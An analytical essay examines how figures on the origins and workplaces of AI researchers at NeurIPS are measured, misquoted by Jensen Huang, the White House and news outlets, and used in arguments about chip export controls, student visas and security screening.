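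The starting figure is also suspiciously low. The study used papers from 2003 to 2022. If it had no earlier data, it could detect a return in 2004 only if the researcher had published abroad within the previous year or so. By 2022, it would detect the return of anyone who had published abroad in the previous 19 years. Returns have very probably increased, though by much less than a factor of 45.

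### Well-known returns

Several prominent AI researchers have returned to China. Yang Zhilin, one of the ten in the follow-up who moved to China, studied at Tsinghua and earned a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon. In 2023 Yang founded Moonshot AI, a Chinese company that makes the Kimi models and has raised more than a billion dollars. Of the other nine, one also founded a company, two took senior jobs at large technology companies and five became professors at leading universities. International Intrigue's *IS China winning the AI talent race?* adds Song-Chun Zhu, who returned in 2020, and Guo-Jun Qi, who returned in 2025.

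A list of researchers who have moved to China can grow quickly even if only a small share move each year. If 3,100 to 3,600 Chinese graduates in the United States have papers at NeurIPS, and 10% of them move to China every six years, about 52 to 60 would move each year. A newspaper could report one move a week and the 87% figure could still be correct.

The lists also tend to be broader than the claim they support. The South China Morning Post's *10 scientists and experts who have left US and UK for China* (2026) covers Britain as well as the United States and many fields besides AI. Omar Yaghi, the Nobel laureate on the list, is a chemist born in Jordan.

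Business Report's *Is America losing its edge in the global talent race?*, by contrast, mentions Hong Wang and Yu Deng, mathematicians who began their education in China, made their careers in the West and won Fields Medals in 2026. Reporters rarely write about an engineer who stays in the same job in California, so famous cases are no help in estimating the rate at which researchers leave.

Staff lists can mislead in a similar way. The Hoover Institution found that most of the DeepSeek authors who had trained in the United States had returned to China. But those who stayed in America were unlikely to appear on a Chinese company's papers, so the US-trained authors listed were bound to be mostly returnees.

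However, the rate does not measure how much each departure matters. The return of Moonshot's founder alone may have done more for Chinese AI than dozens of ordinary returns would have.

### Students who never come

Sheehan and Zhuang worried more about fewer researchers arriving than about researchers leaving, and the rise in graduate study within China suggests they were right. The Carnegie Endowment study gives two likely reasons for this rise: China's AI industry has more jobs, and American visa rules have become stricter, especially for Chinese graduate students in science and engineering. NeurIPS data cannot show how much each contributed. Most of the increase in retention came between 2019 and 2022, when the pandemic also made travel difficult.

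Universities and politicians can also reduce arrivals directly. The Economist reports that Purdue University withdrew offers to more than 100 graduate students in 2025, most of them Chinese, after lawmakers asked it to document its researchers' ties to institutions in China. These students would not appear in a study of departures.

The newest enrolment evidence points to fewer arrivals. According to the Council of Graduate Schools' *2026 International Flash Survey Brief* (2026), American graduate schools received fewer international applications for fall 2026 than for the year before, and made fewer offers. The drop was larger for master's programs than for doctoral ones, and the schools agreed that some applicants had turned down offers over visa concerns. These early figures cover students of all nationalities, not just Chinese students. One person may apply to ten universities, so applications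 can fall faster than the number of applicants. Universities may also have made fewer offers because they had less money.

Visa statistics would add information about nationality but little about AI, since the usual totals are not broken down by students' intended field of study. They also don't measure departures, because a Chinese graduate who stays in the United States may not need a new visa, and one who leaves does not return the old one.

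Fortune, citing Stanford's AI Index, reported a much steeper decline. The number of AI scholars moving to the United States had fallen by 89% since 2017, and apparently by 80% in the past year alone. If both numbers are right, arrivals were still at 55% of their 2017 level a year earlier, then fell to 11%. Some of that drop may be due to a delay in the data, because a database that relies on papers or online profiles will miss people who have only just moved. The figure also covers all nationalities, and it may leave out arrivals from China altogether if it comes from Zeki, which supplied the AI Index's national totals and does not cover China. More researchers were still entering the United States than leaving it.

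Most students who turned down an American university in 2026 would have published their first papers there in 2028 or later and finished their doctorates in the early 2030s. Their absence therefore could not appear in data from the 2025 conference.

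## How do the figures change as they are repeated?

Most people come across these statistics in a speech, a news story or an official report, usually without their definitions. A small change of wording, such as "in China" instead of "from China", can then turn one statistic into another.

### Half of the world's AI researchers

Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, has often said that half of the world's AI researchers are Chinese, or that half of them are in China. He made an early version of the claim in Taipei in May 2025, in Stratechery's *An Interview with Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang* (2025). He said that "50% of the world's AI researchers are Chinese" and soon afterwards mentioned the many researchers from China at Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind, so the 50% seems to include people who work abroad. Later in the interview, however, he described China as the market "where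 50% of the developers are". This version leaves out everyone abroad and adds people who build software with AI but do no research.

Dao Insights' *50% AI researchers are Chinese* (2025) gives the impression that the first remark came from Huang's keynote at the Computex trade fair earlier the same day. It also notes that Chinese publications widely repeated the line.

Nine days later, Huang described all of these researchers as based in China. In a statement on export controls, he spoke of "half of the world's AI researchers based there", according to the transcript of Nvidia's *Q1 2026 Earnings Call* (2025). Later in the call, the wording changed to "half of the world's AI talent", according to The Standard's *Nvidia discloses more China risks but CEO praises Trump*.

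By August, other people were repeating the number to Huang in different words. In Nvidia's *Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2025), a Morgan Stanley analyst recalled Huang saying that half of the "AI software world" was in China. Huang replied that about 50% of the world's AI researchers "are in China". The National (2025) quotes a similar line from a Yahoo Finance interview at about the same time.

For some occasions there is only a reporter's paraphrase, which is weaker evidence of what Huang said:

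- Sarawak Tribune's *China home to 50% of world’s AI researchers*, a news agency story about a visit to Beijing in July 2025, quotes Huang directly on several subjects but not on the figure in its headline.
- Jason Ma (2025), in *Jensen Huang says Nvidia went from 95% market share in China*, reported an October interview in which Huang put about half of the researchers in China.
- Chon (2025), in *Nvidia’s Huang defends China tech talent at DC conference*, reported that Huang had said several times that week that half of them "come from China".

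On the last of these occasions, Huang was arguing that the United States should remain a country where immigrants want to study and work. The relevant group for that argument is researchers who come from China, whereas for an argument about selling chips in China it is researchers who are in the country.

In December 2025, Huang went back to the original wording. CSIS's *NVIDIA’s Jensen Huang on Securing American Leadership on AI* (2025), a transcript from a Washington think tank, records him saying that 50% of researchers "are Chinese". But he listed this among the strengths of China's own AI industry, then said that China would use "these AI researchers" to build a complete set of technologies for itself. A count by origin includes many people who work in California and would not be helping China do this.

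Huang used the two meanings even closer together in an April 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He said that most researchers "in all of these AI labs are Chinese", then that "They have 50%" of the world's AI researchers. Within a few sentences, he had raised China's share from 50% to "most of the AI researchers".

| Date | Occasion | Where Huang put the 50% | Closest NeurIPS figure at the time |
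|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Interview in Taipei | "are Chinese" | 47% (first degree) |
| May 2025 | Same interview | "where 50% of the developers are" | None |
| May 2025 | Earnings call | "based there" | 28% (workplace) |
| July 2025 | Visit to Beijing | At home in China* | 28% (workplace) |
| August 2025 | Earnings call | "are in China" | 28% (workplace) |
| October 2025 | Investment firm's interview | In China* | 28% (workplace) |
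| October 2025 | Washington conference | "come from China"* | 47% (first degree) |
| December 2025 | Think tank event | "are Chinese" | 47% (first degree) |
| April 2026 | Podcast | "They have 50%" | 51% (first degree) or 37% (organization) |

*Reporter's wording.

Huang gave no source in any of these transcripts. The most likely one is MacroPolo's finding that 47% of authors at NeurIPS 2022 had a first degree from China, which was the newest figure of its kind until The Economist published its count in March 2026. The margin of error is up to 7 points, so "half" is a fair way to round it.

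The claim that half of the researchers are in China had much less support. MacroPolo found that 28% of authors worked in China, so Huang's figure was nearly twice as high. About 20% of authors had Chinese first degrees but worked abroad, mostly in the United States, and the wording "in China" counts them as if they worked in China. Even the September 2026 results from the Carnegie Endowment put only 41% of authors in China.

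These figures all describe authors at one selective conference, but Huang spoke of the world's AI researchers. Broader headcounts disagree about whether half of those researchers could be in China. Dongbi Data counted 52,000 in China and over 63,000 in the United States, so China had at most 45% of the two countries' combined total. Digital Science's newer count found 51,000 in China and 14,000 in the United States, so China would have at least half if all other countries together had fewer than about 37,000. Huang's claim could therefore be true under a broad definition of a researcher, but nothing suggests that he was using Digital Science's count, which came out after most of these remarks.

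The version about developers is the hardest to support. The White House report on AI talent, published four months before the Taipei interview, said that most AI-related projects on GitHub, a website where programmers share code, were based in the United States. The number of projects is a poor measure of the number of developers, since a project may have one author or a thousand, but it is still some evidence against the claim.

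Whether most researchers in the AI laboratories are Chinese, as Huang said, also depends on the laboratory and the definition. At Meta's superintelligence laboratory, 7 of the first 11 researchers (64%) were born in China, according to a memo described in the New York Times story that The Star reprinted. On the leaked list that The Economist cited, which probably covered more people, 50% were "from China". But only 15% of the contributors to OpenAI's GPT-5 had a degree from a Chinese university.

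Along with the 50% figure, Huang said at the December event that China had published 70% of "last year's" AI patents. The 70% was probably China's share for 2023, not 2024. The 2024 share was a little higher, so the mistake slightly understated China's position.

### One sample in three official-looking places

The White House Council of Economic Advisers repeated MacroPolo's workplace shares in its AI Talent Report, published in January 2025, in the last week of the Biden administration. According to the report, the share of top AI researchers working in the United States fell from 59% in 2019 to 42% in 2022, while the share working in China rose from 11% to 28%. The report explains that "top" means having a paper at NeurIPS.

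But the Council changed one word, writing that these researchers worked in American and Chinese "companies". MacroPolo's shares cover everyone at a country's institutions, including professors and doctoral students. In Sheehan and Zhuang's follow-up of 100 Chinese graduates, 87 were still at American institutions after six years, and only 41 of those 87 worked for companies. A reader of the Council's sentence might conclude that American companies employed 42% of the world's best AI researchers, when the true share was probably about half that or less.

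The report's summary states that the United States "still produces a larger share of top AI researchers", whereas MacroPolo found that 47% of the authors had first degrees from China and about 18% from the United States. The Council was apparently counting where people finished their education, since it claims in the body of the report that the United States produces 90% more top AI researchers with doctorates. MacroPolo's figures are based on where they began it. Someone with a bachelor's degree from Tsinghua and a doctorate from Stanford is therefore counted as produced by China in MacroPolo's results and by the United States in the Council's.

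The summary and body of the White House report also give different figures for the share of AI-relevant doctorates earned by people without US citizenship, and no change of definition explains the difference. The share is "nearly half" in the summary, but according to the body it has been above 50% since 2003 and reached 59% in 2022. The summary's figure is therefore at least nine points too low for 2022.

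The Council also applied MacroPolo's data to a much larger group. It had good figures for how many people earned doctorates in science and engineering, but not for where they went afterwards, so it assumed that they moved between countries at the same rates as NeurIPS authors and estimated how many would end up in each one. It acknowledged that the conference was "far from a perfect proxy" but thought it would give a reasonable sense of scale. Conference authors may well move more often than other graduates, because employers in several countries compete for them. Using the same method for AI-relevant doctorates alone, the Council found that arrivals and departures in the United States "balance nearly exactly", which is surprisingly neat for such a rough estimate.

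The Council named MacroPolo and the Paulson Institute when it discussed these movements, but the sentences with the 59% and 42% have only numbered notes, so someone who quotes them is likely to credit the Council. The figures then look like government statistics, although they come from samples of 675 and 867 authors whom think tank staff looked up online.

The report later entered the record of a House of Representatives hearing as a print-out of the archived White House web page, dated May 7, 2025. The hearing produced no new data or check of the existing figures. A writer who cites MacroPolo, the White House and Congress for the 42% is therefore citing the same sample three times.

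The unchanged figures also conflict with newer news reports, which use Damien Ma and Binyi Yang's higher American share for 2022. The News International's *China overtakes US as top workplace for AI researchers* (2026), for example, contrasts a "commanding" American share of 46% in 2022 with 34% in 2025. A reader who compares that story with the Council's report will find two different American shares for 2022 and no explanation of why they differ.

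### "Foreign", "domestic" and "lost"

Some changes in wording begin in the studies themselves. MacroPolo defined origin as the country of a person's first degree, then called people who worked outside that country "foreign nationals". MacroPolo's *Regional Dives* changes its wording in a similar way in its charts for Europe and Asia. One chart shows where researchers originate "based on undergraduate degree", and others show each country's dependence on "foreign" talent and how much "domestic" talent stays in its "home country".

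Someone who grows up in Zurich, takes a bachelor's degree at Imperial College London and returns to work at ETH Zurich counts in these charts as foreign talent in Switzerland and as domestic talent that Britain lost. MacroPolo's conclusion that Switzerland depends heavily on foreign talent is probably still right, but a few such people make a difference to a small country's figures.

According to the same text, Japan has "lost 85% of its top-tier AI talent" since 2019 and Singapore has lost 65%. MacroPolo drew a new sample for each conference, so it could not have observed 85% of Japan's best researchers leaving within three years, as the wording suggests. The 85% may be the share of graduates from Japanese universities who worked abroad in 2022, whenever they left, or a fall in the number of authors. It is also based on very few people. MacroPolo warned that some of these samples were small,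 with fewer than 35 researchers for the whole Middle East, and its chart of origins puts Japan among the "others".

The text of an older essay, MacroPolo's *China’s AI Talent Base Is Growing, and then Leaving*, is more careful than its title. It defines Chinese scientists as those who did their undergraduate studies in China, and estimates that about 2,800 of them had papers at NeurIPS over ten years. About three-quarters worked outside China, and about 1,700 were in the United States. The essay gives a margin of error for each estimate. Someone quoting the 1,700 would probably leave out its margin, which is 23% either way, or roughly 1,300 to 2,100 people.

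### Two opposite stories from one study

When Ma and Yang published their results in September 2026, they labelled the workplace shares "AI talent", and journalists then described a larger group or a broader finding. The News International called authors at one conference "the world's leading AI researchers". The headline of Stan's article says China has overtaken the United States "in elite AI talent". China had already led by country of first degree since 2019, so only its lead by country of work was new. The article's browser-tab title is more precise: "More elite AI researchers now work in China than in the US".

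The reports also drew opposite conclusions about Chinese researchers. The News International began its story by saying that Silicon Valley's pull on China's top AI minds was "fading fast". Less than three weeks later, *China struggles to lure foreign AI talent despite incentives* (2026), from the Indian news agency IANS, reported that Chinese researchers "continue to gravitate towards the United States".

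Both were describing the same study. Part of the conflict comes from a sentence in the second story, according to which the share of "Chinese-origin researchers working in the United States" had increased since 2022. That phrase can refer to either of two shares:

| Share | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Of researchers in the US, those with a Chinese first degree | 38% | about 35–42% |
| Of researchers with a Chinese first degree, those in the US | about 34% | about 21–25% |

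(The second row is an estimate from the published shares.)

Ma and Yang reported that the first share had risen by four points. Most readers would probably think the news agency's sentence referred to the second share, which fell by about ten points because many more graduates had stayed in China.

The Carnegie Endowment study and The Straits Times had already begun to present the 30-to-1 ratio, which counts people by where they are, as a count of moves. The study used the label "talent flows", and the newspaper referred to the "opposite journey".

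IANS, which took the study from The Star, changed the wording further. In its version, 30 Chinese researchers were working in the United States in 2025 for each one who "made the reverse move" to China. This compares the number of people working in one country with the number moving to the other. A reader could easily conclude that one American moved to China that year for every 30 Chinese researchers in the United States. At that rate, the sample would include 40 to 50 new arrivals in China in 2025 alone. That is roughly the number of all American graduates in the sample who worked in China, whenever they had arrived.

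The news agency's story did keep one important qualification. It ends with a warning that the effects of recent visa restrictions and cuts to research funding may not show up in the data yet, because many of these researchers decided to study or work in America years ago.

### A MacroPolo website with new numbers

The most misleading version of these statistics is on archivemacropolo.org, a website that used to carry the genuine ones. Copies of the site saved in December 2025 show MacroPolo's essays under a notice from its staff, who wrote that the Paulson Institute had closed MacroPolo after eight years and that "no new work will be published" on the site.

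By June 2026, the same address had a "Version 3.0" of the Global AI Talent Tracker. By November, the home page, *Mapping AI's Global Landscape*, included the line "we continue to produce data-driven analysis" and listed the New York Times, Bloomberg and several other organizations as having cited "our research". Many publications did cite the original MacroPolo, but those citations are not evidence for figures that appeared after it had closed. Neither the tracker nor the home page identifies the people behind the new material, and the address alone does not establish who they are.

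The new figures conflict with both the original series and its successor:

| | MacroPolo, NeurIPS 2022 | MacroPolo Archive, "Version 3.0" | Carnegie Endowment, NeurIPS 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First degree in China | 47% | 38% | 57% |
| Of these, work in China | 57% | 11% | 69% |
| All authors working in the US | 42% | 59% | 34% |

If 38% of the authors had Chinese first degrees and 11% of those worked in China, they would make up only about 4% of all authors. Very few people without a Chinese degree work there, so China's total share could hardly be above 5% or 6%. MacroPolo put that share at 28% for 2022, and both counts of the 2025 conference put it near 40%. For all these figures to be right, China's share of NeurIPS authors would have had to fall by most of its 2022 level by 2024, then more than recover within a year.

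Some of the numbers seem to come from older editions. The 59% for the United States matches MacroPolo's share for 2019. The home page gives the share of top researchers who trained in China as 47%, which is MacroPolo's figure for 2022, while the tracker gives 38%. The home page also says that 72% of these researchers now work in the United States. According to a quotation below, this number explains the rivalry between the two countries better than any white paper on trade. By the estimate above, the true share was about a third in 2022 and has fallen since.

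The size of the dataset is just as doubtful. The tracker's 4,622 researchers are supposedly "all authors" of the 9,087 papers it lists, or about one author for every two papers. NeurIPS 2025 had 4.4 different authors per paper. At that rate, 9,087 papers would have about 40,000 authors, or somewhat fewer if people who published at more than one conference are counted once.

The tracker also describes them as authors at NeurIPS 2024 alone, but that would still mean only 1.3 authors for each of the 3,587 papers it lists for that conference. WIRED's count of the same conference covered 4,497 papers, so the tracker's number of papers seems to be wrong too. The tracker excludes people who work only in industry "where possible", but this rule would have to remove more than two-thirds of the authors to explain the gap.

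The tracker also repeats the original's shift in wording from where researchers studied to where they were born. It records the country of a researcher's undergraduate degree but attributes the American lead to "foreign-born talent".

Old links make these figures more likely to spread. A 2025 footnote that linked to a MacroPolo essay at this address may now lead to the new material, and the tracker has kept the series' name and numbering. The figures themselves are the surest way to recognize the new material. A claim that only 11% of China's top graduates stay there, or that 72% of them work in the United States, did not come from MacroPolo's 2022 edition or from Carnegie.

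### From country to ethnicity

In its broadest use, "Chinese" refers to people of Chinese ancestry in any country. After the chart of papers at the ICLR conference spread online in May 2026, the South China Morning Post put the phrase "basically a Chinese racket" in its headline. As a description of AI research, the phrase includes researchers in Singapore and Chinese Americans as well as researchers in China. The chart recorded only the institutions on each paper, not anyone's ancestry.

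The NeurIPS data give a rough idea of how much such a total inflates China's share. In 2025, 41% of the authors worked in China. Adding people with Chinese first degrees who worked elsewhere brings the total to about 58%. Wang's data on American computer science professors include about a third more people of Chinese descent than people with first degrees from mainland China. If the same is true of NeurIPS authors in the United States, counting everyone of Chinese descent there would raise the total to about 63%, even before adding Singapore. That is 22 points more than the share who worked in China.

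Adding Singapore to the Chinese total mixes a count by workplace with a count by ethnicity. If every author at a Singaporean university counts as Chinese, the total includes the Malay, Indian and European researchers who work there. If only those with Chinese names count, it includes people whose families have lived in Southeast Asia for generations and who have no more connection with Beijing than many Chinese Americans do.

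Counting people by ethnicity reveals little about a country's strength, as Huang's own career shows. Dao Insights describes him as the "Taiwan-born American founder" of Nvidia. A count by citizenship or employer would assign him to the United States, but a count of everyone of Chinese descent would add him to China's side, even though he heads America's leading AI chip company.

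## Which policy arguments do the figures support?

Opponents of chip controls cite these statistics to argue that China will succeed without American hardware. Supporters of easier visas use them to show how much the United States needs Chinese researchers, while supporters of tighter visas use them to warn that the country is training a rival's workforce. Commentators also treat them as evidence of who is winning the AI race. Each of these arguments also depends on at least one premise that can't be established by counting conference authors.

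### Can researchers make up for missing chips?

Nvidia's Jensen Huang argues that American controls on the export of AI chips to China cannot work. He made the case to reporters in May 2025, according to the transcript in Tom's Hardware's *Export control was a failure*, and again in the April 2026 interview with Patel. Put together, the argument is roughly this:

1. Half of the world's AI researchers are in China.
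2. Most progress in AI comes from better algorithms, which researchers invent.
3. China can replace the chips it cannot buy by using more of its own weaker ones, since it has plenty of electricity.
4. China will therefore build excellent AI with or without Nvidia.
5. The controls cost American companies a huge market and achieve nothing.

The first step overstates China's share, since 41% of NeurIPS authors worked there in 2025. But correcting the figure to 41% would hardly weaken the argument, and the argument would still fail with a true share of 50% if the second or third step were wrong. The talent figures have no bearing on whether researchers can make up for limited computing power.

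To support the second step, Huang told Patel that chip technology improves by about 25% a year, while better computer science could still improve algorithms tenfold. He gave no period for the tenfold gain, so the two numbers are hard to compare. He then called China's "army of AI researchers" its fundamental advantage.

An invented example shows why this might not defeat the controls. Suppose a country's strength in AI is its computing power multiplied by the efficiency of its algorithms, and that the United States starts with 100 units of computing power and China with 20.

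| Situation | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Equal algorithms | 100 | 20 |
| Chinese researchers triple efficiency and keep the method secret | 100 | 60 |
| They publish it, and American laboratories adopt it | 300 | 60 |
| They keep it secret, and China also imports 20 units of chips | 100 | 120 |

If the Chinese researchers publish their method, the United States is still five times as strong as China. Publication is realistic, because Chinese companies release many of their models openly. Huang called DeepSeek's model "a gift to the world". If the researchers keep the method secret, the imported chips add 60 to China's total, compared with only 20 before the breakthrough. Good researchers make each chip more valuable, so a Chinese lead in talent could be a reason to keep the controls.

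Patel similarly argued that any extra computing power helps a country train better models, and noted that founders of Chinese AI companies had described computing power as their bottleneck. He said Huawei's 910C chip performs between a third and a half as well as Nvidia's H200. Huang replied that China uses twice as many chips, but agreed that Nvidia's are better. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang*, complained that Huang was inconsistent in claiming both that Nvidia's chips are far superior and that China already has all the chip-making capacity it needs.

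Nvidia has a lot of money at stake. Huang told the reporters in 2025 that the Chinese market could be worth $50 billion the next year, that Nvidia's share of it had fallen from nearly 95% to 50% in four years, and that the controls had forced the company to write off several billion dollars of inventory. This financial interest is a good reason to check his premises, though it doesn't make them false. Mowshowitz thought Huang mostly believed what he said.

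Several experts argued for export controls in an article by Tuquero (2026) for the fact-checking site PolitiFact, *Trump says the U.S. leads China 'by a lot' in AI*. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations said the United States could make better chips than China and far more of them, and that export controls were the government's only way to slow China down. The Trump administration had just allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 chip to China, with a cap on quantities and a 25% tariff. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment said these sales would erode some of the American advantage, because the trend toward larger models favors the country with more chips. In *Scoring the Jensen-Dwarkesh debate*, the economics writer Noah Smith (2026) also concluded that the controls were holding Chinese AI back.

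Huang's second argument could hold even if the controls have some effect. If Chinese developers cannot buy Nvidia's chips, they will write software for Huawei's, and models that spread around the world may come to run best on Chinese hardware. The number of developers in China matters directly to this argument, although Huang's figure of 50% has little support. Patel answered that American laboratories already run their models on several kinds of chip, so developers may not be as tied to one supplier as Huang thinks. He also pointed out that Tesla and Apple sold their products in China for years, and Chinese rivals still emerged.

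### Would easier visas bring more researchers?

Sheehan and Zhuang recommend attracting foreign students with research grants and more certainty about visas, and investing in American high schools. According to 凤凰网, Damien Ma argued in a Washington Post essay in November 2026 that American progress at the frontier of AI depends heavily on talent from China, and he urged the government to revoke a 2020 order that keeps out some Chinese graduate students.

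Some politicians and security analysts agree. Raja Krishnamoorthi, then the top Democrat on the House committee on China, warned that a new Chinese visa could lure away technology workers while the United States was raising barriers, according to Bloomberg Government's *New Chinese Visas to Poach US Tech Talent, House Democrat Warns* (2025). Helen Toner of CSET said that if she wanted to help China win, the first thing she would do is disrupt the flow of talent into the United States.

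The argument rests on the share of researchers at American institutions who took their first degree in China, which was 38% in 2022 and between about 35% and 42% in 2025. This figure describes people who have already come. An argument for changing the rules also has to show that the rules keep good AI researchers out, that more would come without them, and that the newcomers would stay. The first two claims are much less certain than the third, for which there is decent evidence. After ten years, 81% of Chinese science and engineering doctorate recipients were still in the United States.

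The 2020 order, Proclamation 10043, denies student and exchange visas to some Chinese citizens at graduate level and above, according to the University of Massachusetts (2020). It applies to those who have studied at, worked for, done research for or received funding from an organization that supports "military-civil fusion", China's policy of sharing technology between civilian and military users. It does not cover undergraduates or graduate students without such ties.

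Estimates of its effect vary widely:

- CSET predicted in 2021 that it could block 3,000 to 5,000 students a year, about a fifth of new Chinese enrollments in American graduate programs in science and engineering, according to Zhu (2021), in *Students hit out at US visa refusals*.
- FDD (2025), a Washington think tank that focuses on national security, wrote that it had prevented nearly 3,000 students from coming.
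- Time reported that around 1,000 Chinese scholars had lost visas they already held.

If the second figure is the total for the first five years, it averages about 600 a year, far below CSET's forecast. None of the three figures includes students who saw the rule and never applied.

These estimates cover all of science and engineering. If one in ten of the blocked students would have worked on AI and 80% of those would have stayed, ending the proclamation would add 48 to 400 AI researchers a year. By comparison, about 3,100 to 3,600 Chinese graduates at American institutions had papers at NeurIPS 2025. The proposal could therefore be anything from nearly irrelevant to very important. Ma and Yang could narrow the range by counting how many authors now in the United States came from the 11 civilian universities that CSET thought the proclamation might cover.

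It is also unclear how many of these students would still want to come. Washington can change its visa rules, but it can't stop China's AI industry from adding jobs, and ending one restriction would leave others in place. Chen (2026) reports in *China hints at retaliation after US tightens student and journalist visa rules* that a rule announced in July 2026 limits student visas to four years. Most American doctorates take longer than that. According to Stan, the administration has also proposed a fee of $103,265 for new H-1B visas, which many foreign graduates need to work in the United States.

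Unpredictable visa policy may deter students as much as any single rule. In May 2025, Secretary of State Marco Rubio promised to "aggressively revoke" Chinese students' visas. Two weeks later, President Trump announced that a trade deal would let them keep studying at American universities, as The Wire China (2025) reported. A student choosing between a doctorate at Tsinghua and one at Stanford has to guess what American policy will be several years later.

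Brookings' *Why China is winning in tech* objects instead that imported talent is a short-term workaround for weak mathematics teaching and a culture that gives academic achievement too little prestige. But better schools would take more than a decade to produce researchers, and the United States could improve its schools while also recruiting from abroad, as Sheehan and Zhuang suggest.

### Is the United States training a rival's workforce?

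People who want to restrict Chinese students' access make two arguments that are easy to confuse. The first is about theft: a 2020 White House fact sheet presented the proclamation as a way to stop China from using graduate students to steal American technology and intellectual property. In April 2026, the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party held a hearing on the same theme, titled "China's Campaign to Steal America's AI Edge", at which Chan (2026), a Brookings researcher, testified.

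The second argument concerns skills that students acquire legally and take home. *We Trained China's AI Researchers*, an article by Stanford students in The Stanford Review, says that many of China's leading researchers earned doctorates at Stanford, MIT and Carnegie Mellon, then carried "the tacit art of doing research" back with them. But it recommends that the United States make it easier for such people to stay. It also mentions that a generation of Chinese researchers trained at Microsoft's laboratory in Beijing, where American student visas make no difference.

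The argument about skills justifies keeping students out only if enough of them return to China and their American training gives China something it could not have provided itself. The NeurIPS shares show neither. In Sheehan and Zhuang's follow-up of 100 researchers, 87 were still at American institutions after six years and ten had moved to Chinese ones. If the United States had turned all 100 away, it would have lost almost nine researchers for each one it prevented from going home with American training. Turning them away would have benefited the United States only if the average returnee harmed it nearly nine times as much as the average researcher who stayed helped it.

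That could be true of someone like Yang Zhilin, whose company Moonshot makes some of the best open models, but a visa officer can't tell which 22-year-old applicant will found a company like Moonshot. The calculation also changes if younger graduates return more often. If 35 out of 100 went to China and 65 stayed, the ratio would be less than two to one.

Students whom the United States turns away can still become AI researchers, in China or in a third country. More than half of the DeepSeek staff whom the Hoover Institution could trace had never had an affiliation outside China. The Hoover Institution and Stanford researchers behind that finding concluded that neither visa curbs nor export controls alone can now close the talent gap, according to *US chases AI talent abroad as China strengthens its homegrown pipeline* (Hsiao, 2026). The Quincy Institute, a think tank that favors military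 restraint, accepts that limits on access may weaken China but argues that they are likely to weaken the United States more.

Stay rates do not measure the risk of theft, because a researcher can pass on secrets without leaving California, or move to Hangzhou without taking any. A single person with access to the parameters of a leading model could do more damage than a hundred ordinary departures, so precautions may be worthwhile even if theft is very rare. Even a Carnegie Endowment working paper that calls the restrictions "overly broad" accepts that the Chinese government has engaged in illicit technology transfer.

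The proclamation at least targets institutional ties, which are better evidence of risk than nationality. A student paid by a military laboratory may have obligations to it that most Chinese students do not. The test is still crude, because it also covers people who merely studied at such an institution in the past.

Some proposals go much further. *If China targeted our elections, why reward it with 600,000 student visas?* (2026), a Fox News opinion piece reposted by ChinaTechNews, called for major cuts in Chinese student visas and said universities offered "enormous espionage opportunities". The 600,000 in the title is more than twice the number of Chinese students in the United States in 2023–24, which The Wire China put at just over 277,000. Major cuts would mostly affect people with no access to sensitive AI research, such as undergraduates in accounting.

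Another approach is to restrict projects. In August 2026, China Daily's *Proposed US rule triggers fears of research decoupling* reported on a draft rule that could sharply limit federally funded research with China. The state-run newspaper quoted critics who feared a "near-complete decoupling" of the two scientific communities. Counts of researchers by origin are little help in judging such a rule, because an American-born researcher at Stanford may have more collaborators in China than a colleague who graduated from Tsinghua.

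### Why origin does not establish risk

The country of a person's first degree shows where they were studying at about the age of 22. It does not show where their family lives, who funds their work, what they have access to or which country they would side with. Using it for security screening would miss some of the people officials intended to screen and include others who have never been Chinese citizens.

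Even perfect data on where researchers come from would be a poor way to judge whether one of them is a security risk. Suppose there are 10,000 researchers from China and 20,000 from elsewhere, and that one in 1,000 of the first group would pass secrets to Beijing, compared with one in 5,000 of the second. Origin would then raise the risk fivefold, and there would be ten such people in the first group and four in the second. Excluding everyone from China would remove those ten along with 9,990 harmless researchers, and leave the other four in place. Security officers would do better to look at access, undisclosed funding and unusual behavior in both groups.

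Nobody knows the real rates of theft. The closest thing to a large-scale search is the Justice Department's China Initiative, which ran from 2018 to 2022. Beijing Review (2024), a Chinese state magazine, reports, citing a 2023 study by the Princeton sociologist Yu Xie, that the initiative investigated around 150 Chinese scholars and brought criminal charges against 24. That is about one in six, but investigators had chosen these people because of their links to China, and many of the high-profile cases later collapsed. The true rate could be lower than the charges suggest if the suspects were innocent, or higher if the most careful thieves escaped notice.

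The initiative also affected people whom nobody investigated. Sheehan and Zhuang report that in a 2021 survey of university researchers who identified themselves as Chinese, 42% felt that the US government had racially profiled them. The figure does not show how many had been searched, questioned or investigated. The survey covered people of any citizenship in many fields, so the figure is not an estimate for AI researchers with Chinese first degrees. Sheehan and Zhuang do not give the number of respondents, the response rate or a figure for other researchers, all of which affect how much weight the 42% deserves.

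The response rate matters because people with a grievance may be more willing to fill in a questionnaire. If researchers who felt profiled were twice as likely to reply, a result of 42% would mean only about 27% of the whole group felt that way. That would still be more than a quarter, and even mistaken perceptions can influence where people choose to work. Chinese engineers and researchers also told Sheehan and Zhuang about more concrete experiences, such as customs officials confiscating and searching their electronic devices or those of friends.

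Broad security measures cause such experiences, and anyone judging them fairly would weigh that harm against the thefts they prevent. The experiences did not cause a mass departure of AI researchers, judging by the 87 out of 100 who stayed. They could have a larger effect on students still deciding where to study, but the survey covered only people already at American universities.

### Does a talent lead mean winning the AI race?

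Brookings' article on China's technology argues that the competition is fundamentally about the conditions that produce talent, not chips or subsidies. It cites the 12.22 million graduates that Chinese universities expected in 2025, more than double the number of degrees that the United States awards at all levels. China has about four times as many people, so it produces fewer graduates per person. The article acknowledges that quantity is not quality and that China's official urban youth unemployment rate exceeded 20% in 2023, but argues that even a small percentage of so many graduates is a lot of excellent engineers.

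That may be right, but the number of excellent engineers settles who is ahead only if talent is what limits progress. PolitiFact's review considered several other ingredients when it rated Trump's claim that the United States was leading China "by a lot" as half true in January 2026. Tuquero's sources and experts gave this picture:

| Ingredient | Country with the advantage |
|---|---|
| Most capable models | United States, by months |
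| Quality and quantity of AI chips | United States |
| Relations with Taiwan, Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands | United States |
| Electricity generation | China |
| Free, open models | China |
| Research talent | Unclear |

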